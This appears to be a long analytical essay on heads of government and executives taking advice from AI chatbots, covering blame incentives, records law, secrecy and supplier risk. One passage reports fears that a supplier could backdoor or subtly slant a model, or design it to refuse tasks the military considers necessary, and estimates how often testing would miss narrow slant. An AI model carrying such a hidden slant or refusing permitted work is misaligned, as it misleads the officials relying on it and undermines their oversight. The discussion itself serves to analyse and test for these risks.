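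### From quick tasks to heads of government

Horowitz and Kahn chose an aircraft identification task because relatively junior personnel do that work, not elites in the White House. They cite research suggesting that the public is often a good stand-in for elites when there is no reason to expect the two groups to differ. That assumption may not hold for advice-taking, given how differently the security professionals and online workers behaved.

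The biggest difference between these tasks and a leader's decisions is the speed of feedback. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people saw the model's errors within minutes and abandoned it after a string of small mistakes. Leaders seldom get such quick feedback on strategic decisions, so they are less likely to abandon an AI advisor in this way, and also less likely to discover that it deserves more trust. A single public failure could influence them far more than its share of the AI's record, and so could a single success, as Trump's enthusiasm for Grok after its answer about Venezuela suggests.

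Most experiments also show participants the advice automatically, so they reveal little about who would have asked for it. The City Manager Game, in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), is designed to separate receiving advice from seeking it. Participants make forecasts as if they ran a city. In one part of the game advice appears automatically, and in another they have to enter a code within a time limit to get it. Real leaders can choose not to ask, and those who do ask are probably more open to advice than the average volunteer, at least on subjects where they haven't taken a public position.

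Strategic advice is also hard to reduce to a number. If a chatbot suggests a naval blockade that the decision-makers hadn't considered, the weight of advice can't measure its influence, because they had no first estimate to revise. The experiments could therefore miss one of the main ways AI changes strategy.

The experiments are better evidence of what makes people rely on advice than of how much a president would rely on it. Control over the final answer and confidence in one's own judgment probably matter at every level of seniority, but the percentages are unlikely to carry over to presidents. A reasonable guess is that a head of government with a firm view would at first give an AI advisor's contrary forecast a weight below 0.3, as the security professionals did, and more on an unfamiliar subject.

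A weight that low would often leave the decision unchanged. Suppose the minister who moved from 40% to 45% would drop the sanction only if the chance of retaliation were above 50%. The AI's forecast of 60% would have had to receive a weight of more than

(50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5

to stop the sanction. If the minister's first estimate had been 48%, a weight of 0.25 would have been enough, since it would have raised the estimate to 51%.

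## Does accountability hold leaders back from AI advice?

Accountability can slow or speed up reliance on AI advice, depending on whether people punish leaders more for following an AI that was wrong or for overruling one that was right. Following a recommendation seems to give judges and doctors some protection from blame. Critics have mostly attacked political leaders for asking a chatbot at all, which gives those leaders a reason to ask in private.

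### Arguments on both sides

A prime minister answers for a failed sanction no matter who proposed it. The prime minister can dismiss an official who proposed it, and some voters will accept that as a remedy, but no one would be satisfied if the prime minister merely stopped using a chatbot that had proposed it.

Leaders can also be blamed for asking AI for advice when nothing has gone wrong. Ulf Kristersson's critics complained that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT, although he had not named any decision that it changed. Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the top Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight Committees, wrote to President Trump on October 28, 2026 about his conversation with Grok. Their first complaint was that he had consulted Grok, but not Congress, about the operation in Venezuela (House Judiciary Democrats, 2026). The operation had captured Maduro, so they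 were not blaming Trump for following bad advice.

Accountability can also push leaders towards AI advice. If a decision goes badly, a leader who followed a respected system can claim that any reasonable person would have done the same, whereas one who overruled it has left a written warning for an inquiry to find. Companies are often accused of hiring consultants for this kind of protection from blame, and an AI advisor is much cheaper.

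### A model of blame

Suppose a leader receives 10 units of blame for a failed decision and none for a success. The AI's plan fails 25% of the time and the staff's plan 35%. If people blame the leader equally for either failure, the expected blame is 2.5 units for the AI's plan and 3.5 for the staff's, so the leader should follow the AI.

Now suppose that failing on AI advice costs b more. The leader gains from following the AI only when

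0.25(10 + b) < 3.5, so b < 4.

If b is 6, the AI's plan has an expected cost of 4, and the leader will choose the staff's plan. In every hundred such decisions, the country then has ten more failures than it would with the AI's plans. The leader may believe the AI completely but be unwilling to take the extra blame, which looks like algorithm aversion to an outsider.

People might also punish a leader who overrules the AI and then fails. If this costs c more, the leader follows the AI when

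0.25(10 + b) < 0.35(10 + c), so b < 4 + 1.4c.

With b at 6, the choice tips towards the AI once c passes about 1.4. A change of norm could therefore change leaders' behavior quickly, without any improvement in the AI:

| What people punish | b | c | Cost of AI's plan | Cost of staff's plan | Leader follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure only | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | AI |
| Trusting AI | 6 | 0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | Staff |
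| Trusting AI, and to some extent overruling it | 6 | 2 | 4.0 | 4.2 | AI |
| Overruling AI | 0 | 6 | 2.5 | 5.6 | AI |

The outcome in the last row is good only if the AI really is better. With those penalties, the leader would follow the AI's plan even if it failed up to 56% of the time, because the leader would be blamed much more for failing with the staff's plan. Blame can therefore produce automation bias as easily as algorithm aversion. If the penalties b and c are equal, the leader picks the plan that is less likely to fail, so in this model unequal blame distorts the choice, not accountability itself.

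The model assumes that the leader has already asked the AI. Someone who never asks can't overrule the answer, so a leader who worries about c may avoid asking, or ask only when they feel sure they will like the answer. This wouldn't protect leaders if people also blamed them for failing to ask.

Blame for the mere act of asking is a stronger deterrent than either penalty. If asking costs a, whatever happens afterward, and b is zero, then the leader gains from asking and following the advice only when

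2.5 + a < 3.5, so a < 1.

The leader incurs b only in the one case in four when the AI's plan fails, but incurs a every time. One unit of a therefore deters as much as four units of b. Raskin and Garcia's complaint is mostly of this kind.

The heads of AI companies may face different penalties than politicians do. A chief executive who sells a model as good enough for other people's decisions would look foolish if they overruled it and their own decision failed, so c could be unusually high for them. There is no direct evidence on this.

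### Judges who can point to a recommendation

The best evidence that advice can shield decision-makers from blame comes from bail decisions in Kentucky. The state scored each defendant on a checklist. From March 2011 to July 2013, 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high (Minneapolis Fed, *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail*). Judges saw the scores from the start. In June 2011 they also began receiving recommendations, but only for defendants below a cut-off score, according to *Algorithmic Help*, a 2023 summary of the research by Plausibly Exogenous.

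This made it possible to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. Defendants just above and just below the cut-off were very similar, and judges knew the scores of both groups, but only the lower group came with a recommendation. If judges became more lenient only towards that group after June 2011, the recommendation was probably the reason.

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40% in cases near the margin. For example, judges who had been lenient with 30 out of 100 such defendants would now be lenient with 39 to 42.

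The recommendation told judges little or nothing new about the defendant, so something else must have influenced them. Albright suggests that the recommendation reduced their liability for mistakes. A judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime can point out that the state recommended release. In the model, b is negative here because a judge is penalized less for a mistake made on the advice than for one made alone.

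The result fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The effect on decisions is much better established than the reason for it. Judges may also have seen the recommendation as an instruction from the legislature, or accepted it to save time on a busy day. Albright's wording has varied between versions. An earlier abstract of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* names "reputational cover" as the likely mechanism, while the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website says only that recommendations change the cost of certain decisions.

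Elections also test whether fear of blame changes how judges use advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant, but they returned to normal shortly afterward. Misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed, so Angelova and colleagues concluded that this kind of public scrutiny doesn't make judges use algorithms more effectively.

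The judges' caution fits the model. If a judge releases someone against the algorithm's advice and that person behaves badly, an opponent can easily put the mistake in an advertisement, so c rises before an election. If a judge jails someone who would have behaved well, no one can see the mistake. Similarly, a head of government close to an election might follow an AI's warning about a terrorist attack but ignore its advice to relax security. Someone who saw only the leader's response to the warning would think the leader had come to trust the AI.

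Bail judges make the same kind of decision many times, using a tool backed by a legislature. A president who asks a commercial chatbot about a war has no such repetition or legislative backing, so the chatbot's answer probably offers much less protection from blame.

### Doctors, jurors and operators

Medical liability is a useful test of b and c because lawsuits require ordinary people to decide how much to blame a professional. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults one of four stories about a doctor choosing a drug dose. In each, the AI recommended either standard or unusual care, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants then judged the doctor's decision as jurors might.

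Doctors who accepted AI advice to give standard care faced a lower risk of liability than doctors who rejected it. But doctors got no similar protection from rejecting unusual AI advice and giving standard care instead. Participants therefore did not treat using AI as reckless in itself, which suggests that b was small. When the AI agreed with normal practice, c was clearly above zero.

This is more encouraging than many doctors seem to expect. One professional interviewed by Yu and colleagues did not want to follow an algorithm unless its makers accepted liability. If doctors overestimate b, they will reject good advice to avoid a penalty that jurors wouldn't impose. But a written scenario about a dose is much simpler than a real trial. Leaders also have no close equivalent of standard care, since there is no textbook response to a naval blockade, and half the electorate may want them to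 fail.

Blame also doesn't always fall on the person with the most control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined accidents with highly automated systems, including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Elish argues that people who work with such systems can take the blame when they fail, even if those people had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

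These case studies were chosen to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often this happens. But they complicate the claim that leaders can't pass blame to a machine, because a leader can blame the person operating it instead. After the false report about a Chinese ship, for example, a senior official could blame the analyst for using a chatbot badly and not mention the lack of a single standard for checking its output.

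A leader in that position may demand more AI while subordinates try to avoid it or hide it. If a general gets the credit for a faster headquarters and a captain gets the blame for a wrong target, the general has a low b and the captain a high one. Some captains will respond by checking the AI's work carefully, which is desirable, but others will use the AI without mentioning it in their reports.

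### Who owns a president's prompts?

The Presidential Records Act of 1978 makes records of a president's official work the property of the United States. It covers documents, including electronic ones, that the president, the vice president or their staff create or receive as part of their duties. Raskin and Garcia argue that the Act covers the questions Trump and his aides ask chatbots and the answers they get.

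They are probably right about an exchange on a White House computer, since the act's definition depends on a document's purpose and not on who or what wrote it. The conversation with Grok could be a harder case. If Musk typed the questions on his own phone and read out the answers, Trump may not have created or received a document.

The act gives the public very little access while a president is in office. The president controls the records until the term ends and can destroy those without lasting value, but must first get the views of the Archivist, who runs the National Archives, and in some cases wait 60 days. The public can usually request the rest five years after the president leaves office, though restricted categories such as foreign policy and confidential advice can stay closed for up to 12 years. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so the public might first read his questions about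 Venezuela in 2034, or in 2041 if he restricts them.

On April 1, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Presidential Records Act is unconstitutional and that the president need not comply with it. The executive branch customarily treats such opinions as binding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping*. NOTUS's *Justice Department Says the Presidential Records Act Is Unconstitutional* quotes a White House promise that Trump will still keep a "rigorous records retention program".

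The next day, the White House counsel told staff to preserve anything related to their duties, in any medium. But he told them to keep text messages only if these were the sole record of a decision or contained information not available elsewhere. If staff treat chatbot conversations like text messages, an aide could summarize an answer in a memo and delete the chat. The summary would probably leave out the exact question, and without it nobody could tell whether the aide had asked in a slanted way.

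In May, in *American Historical Association v. Trump* (2026), Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found the act likely constitutional and ordered White House staff to obey it and stop relying on the new guidance. The order does not cover the president or vice president, because courts generally don't issue injunctions against a president's official acts. Bates saw a substantial risk that the government was failing to keep records that were made on personal devices, created by the president himself, or thrown away by him. A president's own chat with Grok could fall into all three categories. Staff would have to keep a copy if he passed the chat to them, but he could avoid that by keeping it on his phone.

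The government has appealed. Its only argument is that the entire act is unconstitutional, according to the American Historical Association, one of the groups that sued. Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* reports that appeals judges pressed the government's lawyer hard in October. The case could still reach the Supreme Court, according to Johnson's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026).

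This dispute makes the White House's reply to Raskin and Garcia hard to interpret. The Korea Times reports that an unnamed official told Politico the administration preserves all records required by law. From most administrations, that would be a commitment to follow the Records Act, but this one considers the act void, so the statement could mean much less, at least for the president's own chats.

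Raskin and Garcia had asked for a closed-door briefing by November 11. Cortellessa, writing just before the midterms, notes that they would be in line to chair their committees if Democrats won the House. As chairs, they could back their next request with a subpoena.

### Are chatbot conversations privileged?

Company executives face a more immediate risk because an opponent in a lawsuit can demand documents within months. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice, and the work product doctrine protects material prepared for litigation. In two February 2026 rulings, courts reached different conclusions on whether such protections cover work done with AI.

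In United States v. Heppner, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected a defendant's exchanges with Claude. After a grand jury subpoena, the defendant had used Claude to analyze his legal exposure in a securities fraud investigation. His lawyers hadn't told him to do this, as the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* points out. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges when they searched his home, according to HSF Kramer's *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged* (2026). Neither the judge nor the parties could find an earlier case on the question.

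The ruling is narrower than it first appeared. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) argues that Rakoff applied ordinary rules that hold for any technology, and that using AI doesn't automatically waive privilege. Another court had protected AI-assisted work product a week earlier, in Warner v. Gilbarco, according to AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner*. A Texas court has since held that a consultation with ChatGPT in a commercial dispute was privileged, the Israeli newspaper Globes reported in June 2026.

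Until higher courts settle the matter, a cautious chief executive should assume that a rival's lawyers could read a chatbot conversation about whether a merger is legal. The executive would have a better claim to protection than Heppner had if the company's lawyers directed the conversation, but involving them would be slower and would remove much of the appeal of a private chatbot.

None of these rulings settles whether freedom-of-information law covers a minister's chatbot logs. A department, not a court, decided to release some of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT exchanges, but the release still showed other ministers that a journalist could read what they ask.

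### Would disclosure deter leaders or drive them out of sight?

The government's lawyers in the records case argued that eventual disclosure discourages honest advice. Judge Bates was unconvinced, because the public won't see an adviser's unpopular opinion until long after anyone cares, and every president for nearly 50 years had complied with the act. His answer is persuasive for human advisers but less so for a president's own questions to a chatbot. A former president might still care in 2034 if the public could read an ignorant question he had asked.

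Leaks are probably a greater deterrent than archives. TIME revealed Trump's conversation with Grok about ten months after it took place, because someone in the room talked. The Records Act would have kept the record of it closed for at least eight years.

The blame model can show how leaders might respond to a higher risk of exposure. Suppose that b is 6 and that people impose it only if they find out about the AI. A ministry's official system logs everything, so a failure exposes the consultation 90% of the time. A personal phone exposes it 20% of the time. The expected costs are then:

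- official system: 0.25(10 + 0.9 × 6) = 3.85
- personal phone: 0.25(10 + 0.2 × 6) = 2.8
- staff's plan: 3.5

The leader won't consult AI on the official system but will on the phone. A rule that exposes only official chats would therefore shift the leader's AI use to the phone without changing how much the leader relies on it. The leader would avoid AI altogether only if the chance that phone chats would be exposed rose above two thirds.

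This fits survey evidence that many executives hide their use of AI. They have other reasons to keep quiet, such as competition, but if they expected credit for consulting AI, they would probably be more open about it.

Leaders publish AI advice when it helps them, as President Lee and his opponents did with rival answers from Gemini. Voluntary disclosure will therefore give the public a flattering sample, in which the AI nearly always agrees with the leader. An automatic log of every exchange would be much more informative, especially if it stayed sealed for some years so that b fell as public interest faded.

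Disclosure rules would probably deter some aides and ministers, who work on official devices and have bosses to fear. The same rules would probably push presidents and chief executives towards private use, which seldom leaves a track record.

### Bryson on presidents and chatbots

In October 2026, Joanna Bryson, a researcher on AI ethics and governance, answered a Korean journalist's questions about the Lee affair. In her full replies, published as *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (Bryson, 2026), she doubts that anyone can easily monitor whether a president is using AI well. She would rather rely on the institutions around the president. She thinks that the more powerful a person is, the more important it is that they work within a network that holds their power to account.

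Bryson argues that there are separate rules for using generative AI well and for making sensitive executive decisions well, and that a president who uses AI for such a decision must follow both. A president who has to justify a military operation to a legislature must give reasons that hold up regardless of who suggested them. In the model, people would then blame the leader for bad reasons and not for the source of the advice, which would bring b and c closer together.

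This approach depends on institutions that may not work. Congress had not authorized the Venezuela operation, so knowing what Grok told Trump would not have restored that missing check. Bryson praises South Korea's efforts to hold its presidents to account, but many countries have done less.

Bryson also recommends that leaders say where their knowledge comes from so that others can check it. This takes extra work with a chatbot, because the sources it lists may not be what produced its answer, and somebody has to read them to see whether they support it. To set an example, she put the prompt and the name of the system on the slide when she used an AI-generated image in a talk. If leaders did the same with a political question, opponents could ask it again in neutral words and compare the results.

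When an answer isn't easy to find, Bryson asks several independent models, preferably from different countries. If three models are each wrong 25% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is wrong only about 16% of the time:

3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ ≈ 0.16.

If all three models make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 25% of the time, so the benefit depends on how different the models are. Asking more models also gives a leader more answers to choose from. A leader who asks five models and publishes only the most agreeable answer can defend the decision more easily without having received better advice, so anyone reviewing the decision would need to see all five answers.

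## How does secrecy affect which AI leaders can use?

Because of secrecy, the AI models that presidents and generals can use for their most sensitive questions are often older than those available to the public. GPT-4 reached an American top secret cloud about 14 months after its public release, and even then officials had to wait for approval to use it. The Pentagon now aims to cut the delay to 30 days. A leader who doesn't want to wait can ask an ordinary chatbot, but it won't have access to the secret facts, and the question may give away a plan.

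### From public release to a classified network

According to the German broadcaster DW, the US government sorts classified information into three main levels: confidential, secret and top secret. The Pentagon has a separate scale for computer networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes Impact Level 6 as the level for secret data, and Impact Level 7 as a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. Levels 4 and 5 are for sensitive but unclassified information.

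A ruling in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), contains unusually detailed evidence on how Claude got through this process. A commercial model generally has to pass five steps before it can give advice based on secrets:

1. Officials check the system's security and decide what information it may hold. Claude got this authorization for Levels 4 and 5 in June 2025.
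2. For the most secret work, a cloud company installs a copy of the model on computers with no connection to the internet.
3. The company and the staff who handle classified work get security clearances. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance.
4. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test the model with prompts that mimic real work, and compare its answers with those of people.
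5. Staff connect the model to secret data. Until they do, a chatbot on a top secret network knows no more secrets than the one on a phone.

A company that has put one model on isolated computers keeps its clearance and can run its next model on the same machines, so later models should arrive faster. But each new model needs its own testing. Anthropic can't update Claude the way it would ordinary software, so it has to train a new model to replace the old one.

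GPT-4 is the case with the clearest dates. Microsoft put it in an isolated top secret cloud in May 2024, but officials couldn't use it until the government accredited it. In an interview with DefenseScoop, a Microsoft executive declined to predict when that would happen (*Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use*, 2024). McKay's *Microsoft Deploys Secure, Air-Gapped GPT-4 AI Model for US Intelligence Agencies* reports that the company had spent 18 months on the work, including overhauling a supercomputer in Iowa, so it must have started around November 2022, before GPT-4 was public. Six days after Microsoft announced the deployment, OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-4o.

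| Model | Public release | Government use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | In a top secret cloud by May 2024 | About 14 months, plus accreditation |
| Claude | March 2023 | Intelligence and defense agencies from 2024 | About 9 to 21 months |
| Mythos, from Anthropic | Not yet public in April 2026 | National Security Agency, reportedly, that month | None |

The Claude figure is the time it took for Anthropic's models to first arrive, and some of the early use may have been on unclassified systems. Mythos shows that a favored agency can get a model before the public does, at least for cyber work. The network it ran on has not been disclosed.

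In January 2026 Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to get the latest models to its staff within 30 days of public release. His memo made this a "primary procurement criterion", according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that he also wanted security offices to accept each other's authorizations more quickly. In May the Pentagon cleared eight companies' AI for classified networks (Impact Levels 6 and 7), but it didn't say when staff could start using it, so outsiders can't tell whether the department is meeting the 30-day target.

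The difference between the two delays is large. If models became twice as useful every six months, one that was 14 months old would be only a fifth as useful as the newest:

2^(−14/6) ≈ 0.20.

At 30 days the figure would be about 0.89. Usefulness on strategic questions probably grows much less steadily than this, but the direction is right. Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, makes the same point about government in general, that a fixed delay can become a growing gap in capability. She also warns that agencies adopting AI in a rush, for example after a crisis, may cut corners on testing. Thirty days is very little time to test whether a model gives bad advice about a war, unless testing starts before release.

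### What secrecy does to the advice

An advisor without secret information can reason well and still be wrong. Suppose a public chatbot gives an 80% chance that a rival state will retaliate against a sanction, because it retaliated against the last four. If the ministry has intercepted a call in which the rival's president rules out retaliation, the chatbot's forecast is nearly useless. Lacking secret information matters most when the answer depends on one hidden fact, such as whether an army has orders to move. It matters less for public information that changes slowly, such as trade dependence. Amateurs without access to secrets have forecast about as well as intelligence analysts who had it.

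Connecting the model to secrets solves that problem but makes the advice much harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude or the risk scores that the government version records for them. By contrast, when the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, in 2025, Anthropic found out and worked with the government to fix it. If a model on a classified network kept misjudging a foreign general, the company would find out only if the Pentagon told it, and academics and journalists probably wouldn't find out at all.

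Secrecy also keeps agencies from learning from each other's results. The false report on a Chinese ship stayed secret for months, and another agency with a similar chatbot could have made the same mistake in the meantime. Agencies also miss out on learning from each other's successes. Suppose ten agencies each score 29 decisions made with an AI advisor and 29 made without it. If the advisor raises the share of good decisions from 70% to 80%, pooling the results would give the agencies about an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, compared with about 14% for each agency alone.

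What does get out is a biased sample, because an agency can announce its successes and classify its failures.

### What a question gives away

All this makes ordinary chatbots tempting, because they are up to date, already on the minister's phone, and usable without booking a secure room. Ulf Kristersson and Peter Kyle both used commercial chatbots in office. The Pentagon partly addresses the problem with GenAI.mil, a secure chatbot platform where staff can ask about unclassified matters more safely.

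A good question contains a lot of information. "If we seize the port on 3 March, will its allies respond?" reveals the target, the date and what the government fears. The supplier's computers have to process those words, and the supplier may store them, let some employees read them or train later models on them, depending on its rules. Spies could try to steal them. Fortune (2024) reported that intelligence agencies worried about both leaks and hacking before they got an isolated model.

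Even a vague question can reveal a great deal. Suppose a spy thinks there is a 2% chance that a president is planning to capture a foreign leader. A president with such a plan has a 50% chance of asking a chatbot how that country's people would react, and a president without one has a 1% chance. If the spy sees the question, the probability of a plan becomes

0.02 × 0.5 / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 0.51.

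Trump asked Grok nearly this question about Venezuela while Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, was visiting him, so Musk may well have learned what Trump was considering. Nothing published suggests that Maduro learned of the question.

A careful leader could disguise the question by asking about "a South American president" and leaving out the dates. But a spy might still guess who the president is, and the chatbot's advice would become more generic and less useful as the leader removed more details.

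### Could an owner slant the answers?

A supplier could also influence leaders without reading their prompts, by training the model to favor certain answers. The supplier may have a stake in the answer, for example when a minister asks its model whether to regulate AI companies. Vaintrob warns that officials may unknowingly come to rely on systems that someone has shaped, perhaps subtly, to advance an agenda.

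In March 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wrote that Claude could contain "hidden biases or backdoors" and that Anthropic might alter it in the middle of a military operation. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the evidence didn't support the claim about alteration. Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. The government then argued that the real danger was a future version that Anthropic had poisoned before delivery, but conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

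In September, however, a different court, a federal appeals court in Washington, accepted that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to block tasks the department considers necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, similarly objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. The worry about refusals is reasonable, but a slanted forecast is harder to detect because it looks like any other forecast. Users can see a refusal and complain, as the public health agency did.

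Testing would catch a crude slant but could easily miss a narrow one. If a model slants one answer in every 1,000, a test with 500 random prompts has about a 61% chance of finding no slanted answers (0.999^500). Testers would do better to focus on subjects where the supplier has something to gain, and to compare the answers with a rival model's.

Governments may prefer AI with a particular slant. In July 2025 Trump signed an order to keep federal agencies from using AI models with ideological biases or social agendas, according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Yet on the day the Pentagon announced its January strategy, Hegseth said that the department's networks, including classified ones, would get Grok, which Defense One (2026) describes as noted for its partisan slant. Leaders are unlikely to notice a bias that matches their own, and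 a supplier that wants to keep a government contract has a reason to provide a model that shares their bias.

### Who gets the newest models?

Heads of AI companies have the best access, because they can use a model before anyone outside the company has heard of it. They can also give it the company's secrets without sending them to another firm.

Anthropic has slightly limited its own head start. In a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The wait wouldn't obviously stop an executive from asking the model about a merger.

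An executive order of June 2026 calls for a voluntary framework that would also give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to an October analysis in Lawfare. This could let officials finish much of the testing by release day. But letting officials examine a model for dangers doesn't make it available to generals for advice, and early access doesn't by itself connect the model to secret files.

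| Who | Earliest likely access | Can they tell it secrets? |
|---|---|---|
| Head of an AI company | During development | Yes, the company's own |
| US officials with early access | Up to 30 days before release | Depends on the network |
| President or minister with a phone | Release day | Not safely |
| US planner on a classified network | 30 days after release, if the Pentagon meets its target | Yes |

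Suppose a company finishes a new model every 180 days and its chief executive starts using each one 60 days before release. A planner who gets each model 30 days after release is 90 days behind the chief executive, so has an older model half the time. If models reached planners as slowly as GPT-4 did, the planner would always be at least two models behind.

### When the supply stops

On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. People who used Claude for strategic advice also lost it, although advice was neither of these uses. The government's personnel office blocked it the same day, and Treasury staff had lost it by the end of the following week.

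The courts have since split:

- On August 27, exactly six months after the order, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government-wide ban was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.
- On September 25, the appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic under a separate law. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work.

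On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case, and the request was still pending in November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the court will probably grant it, because it has reversed three major rulings in the executive's favor since 2018. An official who plans to depend on Claude would have to do so without knowing the outcome.

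A second interruption was shorter but affected far more people. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*), perhaps because it had no quick way to tell which users were foreign. A Swedish minister who relied on either model for advice could have lost access overnight.

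The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that it would start restoring access the next day. A nineteen-day interruption is a minor nuisance for most users, but it is longer than many crises.

Michael had warned that a supplier might switch off its model during a war. In both cases the US government cut the supply, although Anthropic's refusal led to the first cutoff. This should worry foreign leaders more than American ones, since a Swedish prime minister can't reverse such an order the way an American president can.

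American officials have concluded that they need several suppliers. Michael said in May that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Government Executive reports that Michael Ellis wants the CIA to buy from several companies so that "the whims of a single company" can't limit what it does with AI. If each of two suppliers has a 10% chance of becoming unavailable in a given year, and the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing both that year is only 1%. Using several American suppliers protects a foreign ministry less, because one export order could remove all their models at once.

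Leaders who use several suppliers also learn more slowly how far to trust each one. A minister who divides 100 questions among four models has only 25 answers from each to score. Asking every model all 100 questions would fix this, but with ordinary chatbots, four companies and anyone spying on them could then read every question.

The Pentagon's new suppliers include Reflection, a startup that makes open models. A ministry can download an open model and run it on its own isolated computers, where no supplier can read the prompts or withdraw the copy. The model might still be biased, and it will fall behind newer ones, but an older model that stays available may be the better choice for a government that can't rely on Washington.

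## How could an AI advisor earn justified trust on strategic questions?

An AI advisor could earn justified trust if someone scored its forecasts against those of human staff before any leader acted on them. Proving a small advantage this way takes hundreds of forecasts, which a ministry might need ten months to nine years to collect. The best AI forecasting systems are already about as accurate as top human forecasters on short-term public questions. Much less is known about how good they are at the rest of strategic advice.

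### How many forecasts are enough?

Suppose a ministry's AI advisor and its human staff forecast the same events. The AI gives an 80% chance that a rival will retaliate, and the staff give 70%. If the rival retaliates, the AI's squared error is 0.04 and the staff's is 0.09, so the AI's is lower by 0.05. If the rival doesn't retaliate, the errors are 0.64 and 0.49, so the staff's is lower by 0.15. The AI's advantage in Brier score is the staff's squared error minus the AI's, averaged over many questions.

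Now suppose the AI's true advantage is 0.02, and the differences on single questions have a standard deviation of 0.15. For an 80% chance of detecting the advantage at the usual 5% significance level (two-sided), the ministry needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 / 0.02)² = 7.84 × 56.25 = 441

questions with known outcomes. The number depends heavily on the size of the advantage:

| True advantage | Questions needed | At 50 a year | At ten a week |
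|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 71 | 1.4 years | 7 weeks |
| 0.02 | 441 | 8.8 years | 10 months |
| 0.01 | 1,764 | 35 years | 3.4 years |

An advantage of 0.02 is small but worth having, because it is most of the gap between the general public and some of the world's best forecasters. On ForecastBench, a public forecasting test where lower scores are better, superforecasters have scored 0.096 and the general public 0.121, according to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) expect any edge over a busy prediction market to be only about 0.01 to 0.03.

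The calculation assumes the questions are independent, which strategic questions often aren't. If they come in groups of five about the same war, and the differences within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the ministry needs three times as many questions, or 1,323. The calculation also assumes the AI's advantage stays the same. If the ministry gets a new model every six months, it can score only 260 questions per model at ten a week, which gives it about a 58% chance of detecting the advantage. At 50 questions a year, the chance is about 10%.

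A minister doesn't need this much proof to start paying attention, though. If the AI leads by an average of 0.02 after 100 questions, a minister who began with no opinion should think there is about a 91% chance that it really is better. That is a good reason to read its forecasts, but perhaps not enough to justify going to war based on one.

A single success, such as the Grok answer about Venezuela that impressed Trump, is almost no evidence that an advisor is good. If a good advisor would get such an easy question right 95% of the time and a poor one 85%, someone who initially saw a 50% chance that Grok was a good advisor should raise that to only 53% after one correct answer.

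### AI against the best human forecasters

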